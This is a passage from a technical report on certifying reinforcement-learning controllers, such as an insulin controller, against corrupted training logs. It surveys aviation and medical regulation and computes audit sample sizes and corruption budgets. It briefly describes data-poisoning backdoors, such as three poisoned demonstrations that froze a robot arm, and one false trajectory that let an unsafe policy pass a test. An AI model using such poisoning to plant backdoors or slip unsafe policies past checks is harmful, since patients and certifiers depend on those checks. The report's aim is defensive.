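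EASA (2026) has since proposed an Issue 03 that adds reinforcement learning and systems that may operate with no human present. The comment period closed on 12 August 2026. EASA published a separate proposal, NPA 2025-07, on 10 November 2025 (Czech CAA, *Uveřejnění EASA NPA 2025-07*, 2025). It contains detailed specifications that respond to the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. Unmanned Airspace reported that reinforcement learning would come later and that EASA planned a second proposal in 2026 to apply the framework to particular parts of aviation.

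Industry is writing its own standard, called ARP6983 in the United States and ED-324 in Europe. The joint committee's slides, *ARP6983 / ED-324* (SAE International and EUROCAE, 2025), limit the first issue to supervised models that don't change in use, at level C or below. They also place information security outside its scope, so a developer could follow this issue in full without addressing poisoning. In 2025 the committee hoped to publish in June 2026, but EUROCAE's *WG-114* page now lists ED-324 as a draft with a target date of 31 December 2026. A report on information security has the same target date, and a study of what the standard lacks for reinforcement learning is due in June 2027.

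The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has instead started with individual projects. Bezzecchi and colleagues describe its agreement with Collins Aerospace on how to approve a small neural network that recommends cruising altitudes. Collins supplied test results and described how it had collected and curated the training data. This was a sensible first case because the pilot decides whether to follow each recommendation. The case is less useful for deciding what evidence to demand for a controller that acts on its own.

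### Road vehicles, medical devices and security advice

In December 2024, ISO published ISO/PAS 8800, a specification on safety and AI for road vehicles. It sets out a life cycle for datasets, from requirements to maintenance, and calls for developers to build an argument that the system is safe. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) issued draft guidance on AI-enabled devices in January 2025. The draft calls for manufacturers to explain where their data came from and how they processed them, and it lists data poisoning as a security threat.

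The NIST taxonomy mentioned at the start of this report classifies attacks and describes defences, but it doesn't set requirements. Neither does the data-security sheet that the US cybersecurity agency CISA and its partners issued in 2025. According to ExecutiveGov, the sheet advises organisations to verify the origin of data when collecting it and to carry out quality controls.

| Document | Status | What it asks about training data | Who decides how many errors are acceptable |
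|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Articles 10 and 15 | law, with high-risk duties from December 2027 and August 2028 | as few errors as possible, and measures against poisoning where appropriate | not specified |
| EASA concept paper, Issue 02 | guidance, with Issue 03 proposed | written quality requirements, traceability, separate test data, analysis of stability | the applicant |
| ARP6983 / ED-324 | draft, due December 2026 | data-quality requirements that follow from the system's needs | the developer, through system requirements |
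| ISO/PAS 8800 | published 2024 | a managed life cycle for datasets | the developer, in a safety argument |
| FDA draft guidance | issued January 2025, not binding | an account of data sources and processing | the FDA, for each device |
| NIST taxonomy | published 2025, voluntary | no requirements | nobody |
| CISA data-security sheet | published 2025, voluntary | checks on origin and quality | the organisation |

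### Setting a corruption budget

A certifier can fill this gap by asking the developer for a corruption budget, which is a maximum number of wrong records of a specified kind. The developer would also provide evidence that the log stays within that limit and that the controller remains safe with any number of such records up to it.

A corruption budget should specify the unit being counted and how large each error can be, and "at most 1 per cent corrupted" specifies neither. For an insulin log, a better budget might allow up to 100 wrong hourly records, with any value in any field, of which no more than two come from patients with a true glucose below 80 mg/dL. It should also state whether a missing record counts as an error and whether the budget covers deliberate errors.

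The choice of unit depends on when the errors could happen. Liu and colleagues count trajectories for corruption during data collection and transitions for later changes. A developer can largely rule out unnoticed changes after collection by sealing the log with a cryptographic hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters a single record. The budget then only has to cover errors from before the seal.

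### What a clean sample supports

Suppose an auditor checks *n* randomly chosen records from a log against a reliable source and finds no errors. If a fraction *p* of the log were wrong, the chance of a clean sample would be (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting this to 5 per cent and solving for *p* gives its upper limit at 95 per cent confidence, which is close to 3/*n*. A clean sample of 300 records therefore supports a claim that less than 1 per cent of the log is wrong. In a log of two million transitions, almost 20,000 could still be wrong.

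That is far more wrong transitions than Liu and colleagues' guarantee for single actions covers in the game Freeway. With the heaviest training noise they used, the average certified radius was 160 transitions in two million, or 0.008 per cent. An auditor would need about 37,400 clean records to show that the log was within that limit. At one minute per record, this would take one person 16 weeks, compared with five hours for 300 records. (The radius is also an average over game states, so a certifier should ask for its value in the states where a wrong action would be dangerous.)

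If the auditor finds errors, the sample has to be larger. The table gives the number of records needed to support each limit at 95 per cent confidence.

| Errors found | Under 1% | Under 0.1% | Under 0.008% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 2,995 | 37,400 |
| 1 | 473 | 4,742 | 59,300 |
| 2 | 628 | 6,294 | 78,700 |
| 5 | 1,049 | 10,511 | 131,400 |

A log also must be much cleaner than the limit to have a good chance of passing. If 80 of the two million records were wrong, which is half the limit, a sample of 37,400 would be free of errors only 22 per cent of the time. For a 95 per cent chance of a clean sample, the whole log could contain only about three errors.

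The auditor must fix the sampling plan in advance. Someone who discards each sample containing an error and draws another will eventually get a clean sample from a bad log. If the error rate is exactly at the limit, the chance of getting a clean sample is 5 per cent on each attempt and just over 50 per cent within 14 attempts.

Auditing by trajectory saves work only if the auditor can check a whole trajectory at once, for instance by comparing a patient's chart with the pump's record of what it delivered. At the same noise level, the average radius in Freeway was 102 of 976 trajectories, and 27 clean trajectories are enough to support that limit. But those 27 contain about 55,000 transitions, more than the 37,400 above.

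Sampling is a poor way to find a backdoor that needs only a handful of records. Bühler and Schutera froze a robot arm with three poisoned demonstrations. To have a 95 per cent chance of including at least one of them, an auditor would have to check about 63 per cent of the demonstrations, whatever the size of the dataset. That would be 204 of the 323 in their experiment, or less than an hour of recordings, and about 14,500 of the 22,900 in the community collection they describe.

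### Errors the auditor can't recognise

This arithmetic counts only errors the auditor can recognise. If an auditor notices half of the wrong records in a sample, 300 apparently clean records support a limit of 2 per cent instead of 1. A faulty meter's records can look normal to an auditor who has no second measurement to compare them with, and a larger sample does not solve this problem.

A certifier can measure how well the auditor detects errors by planting known errors in a copy of the log. If the auditor finds 60 of 100 planted errors, the certifier can be 95 per cent confident that the true detection rate is at least 51 per cent. The sample needed for the 0.008 per cent limit then rises from 37,400 to about 73,000. This result applies only to errors like the planted ones, because an auditor who is good at finding mistyped doses may still miss a disagreement between two clocks.

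Because real errors cluster, a dataset can also meet an overall limit on corruption even when every record of a particular situation is wrong. If 400 records in the GLUCOSE training log came from patients close to dangerously low glucose, checking them all at five minutes each would take about 33 hours. That would probably improve safety more than checking several thousand random records.

Finding those 400 is hard because a false reading can place a record in the wrong group. A search for low recorded glucose would miss patients whose meters read too high. The auditor should also look for signs of low glucose other than the reading, such as a nurse giving sugar.

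EASA's concept paper describes a method that could help find situations with little data. It divides the range of each operating condition into intervals, which splits the possible situations into boxes, and counts the data points in each box. This works with a few conditions, but ten conditions with five intervals each would make almost ten million boxes, more than the number of records in most of the logs discussed here. Someone who knows the hazards therefore has to choose which conditions matter.

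### From the budget to a safety claim

The next step is to show that the controller stays safe at every level of corruption up to the budget. A certificate can show this directly if its radius is at least as large as the budget and the certificate covers the right property, such as the chance of a collision or the action in a critical state. If the audit supports a corruption limit of 1 per cent of transitions but the certificate covers only 0.008 per cent, the developer has no proof of safety.

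A developer who has no certificate can corrupt copies of the log, retrain on each copy and count how many of the resulting policies are unsafe. The errors should follow the budget's error model, with some placed at random and others in critical situations. If 59 retrained policies all pass, the developer can say with 95 per cent confidence that fewer than 5 per cent of policies trained on logs corrupted in the same way would fail. This extends EASA's stability objective to test for the particular faults that the log might contain. The test can't establish safety against an attacker, who would look for a rare combination of errors that the 59 trials missed.

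The chances of error also add up. If the audit and the retraining test each have a 5 per cent chance of supporting a false claim, the chance that at least one does could be as high as 10 per cent. A certifier who wanted 99.9 per cent confidence in the 0.008 per cent limit would need about 86,000 clean records, instead of the 37,400 needed for 95 per cent confidence.

### Test data and retraining

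Test data need a separate limit on corruption, which may have to be stricter than the limit for training data. In experiments by Ozisik and Thomas, one false trajectory among 1,500 was enough for a worse policy to pass one kind of safety test. To be 95 per cent sure of finding it, an auditor would have to check 1,425 of the trajectories.

Changing the test requires much less data. If the developer caps the weights, as Panacea does, so that the test can withstand 50 false trajectories, 85 clean ones are enough to support that limit. The developer should also seal the test data before training starts, have different people control the training and test sets, and collect the two sets with different instruments where possible.

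The evidence no longer applies once the developer retrains the controller. EASA doesn't yet accept systems that keep learning in operation, so under its guidance an update means training a new model. EASA also warns in its concept paper that a developer who goes back to the data after a failed test may need a new test set.

Records that have already passed an audit don't need another if their hash is unchanged, but new records do. The new controller's own actions may have produced them, so they can contain kinds of error that the old log did not. If the certified radius stays at 160 while the log doubles to four million transitions, the tolerable share of corrupted records falls to 0.004 per cent and the audit doubles to about 75,000 clean records.

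### What each approach costs and misses

Not everyone would think a worst-case budget of this kind is worth the effort. With one, the certifier doesn't have to predict who might corrupt the log or how. But it requires a very large audit, and the controller performs worse even on clean data, as the certified game policies did. A common fault can also exceed the budget without anyone noticing. And a certificate for a single action proves only that corruption didn't change the action, which could be wrong anyway.

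Some engineers would rather test faults that actually happen than worst-case attacks. A reviewer of Ozisik and Thomas's paper made this objection, which is reasonable because most known errors in logs are accidents. Testing realistic faults costs less and gives results that a developer can act on, such as by replacing a type of meter. But it requires fault rates that few people have measured, and it misses deliberate attacks and any accident nobody thought to include.

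Current law and guidance put more weight on process controls, such as records of where data came from and who had access to it. These controls take little work per record, because a hash protects all two million transitions while an audit samples a few thousand. They also let developers trace an error and remove everything from the same source. The work grows quickly when developers pool data from thousands of contributors. For outside data, EASA lets the applicant start detailed tracing at a later stage if it explains how the source was managed before then. Process controls can miss records that were false when they were entered. If a nurse who is authorized to edit a chart types the wrong dose, the access log will show nothing unusual.

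A fourth view is that the certifier should focus more on an independent safety layer, such as a shield, than on the log. Article 15 permits this, since it allows backup and fail-safe plans as ways to make a system robust. This is probably the best use of a limited budget for a car that can brake, because the shield's few parameters are easy to measure. However, the car may stop too often.

A shield also protects only against the hazards in its rules. One that blocks insulin when glucose is low won't stop a corrupted policy from giving too little insulin for days. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that EASA doesn't lower the assurance level of a machine-learning component just because it is part of a larger system, so adding a shield wouldn't automatically excuse the developer from checking the training data. A certifier who accepts a shield in place of a limit on corruption should at least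 require a list of the hazards the shield doesn't cover and a separate limit for the records relevant to those hazards.
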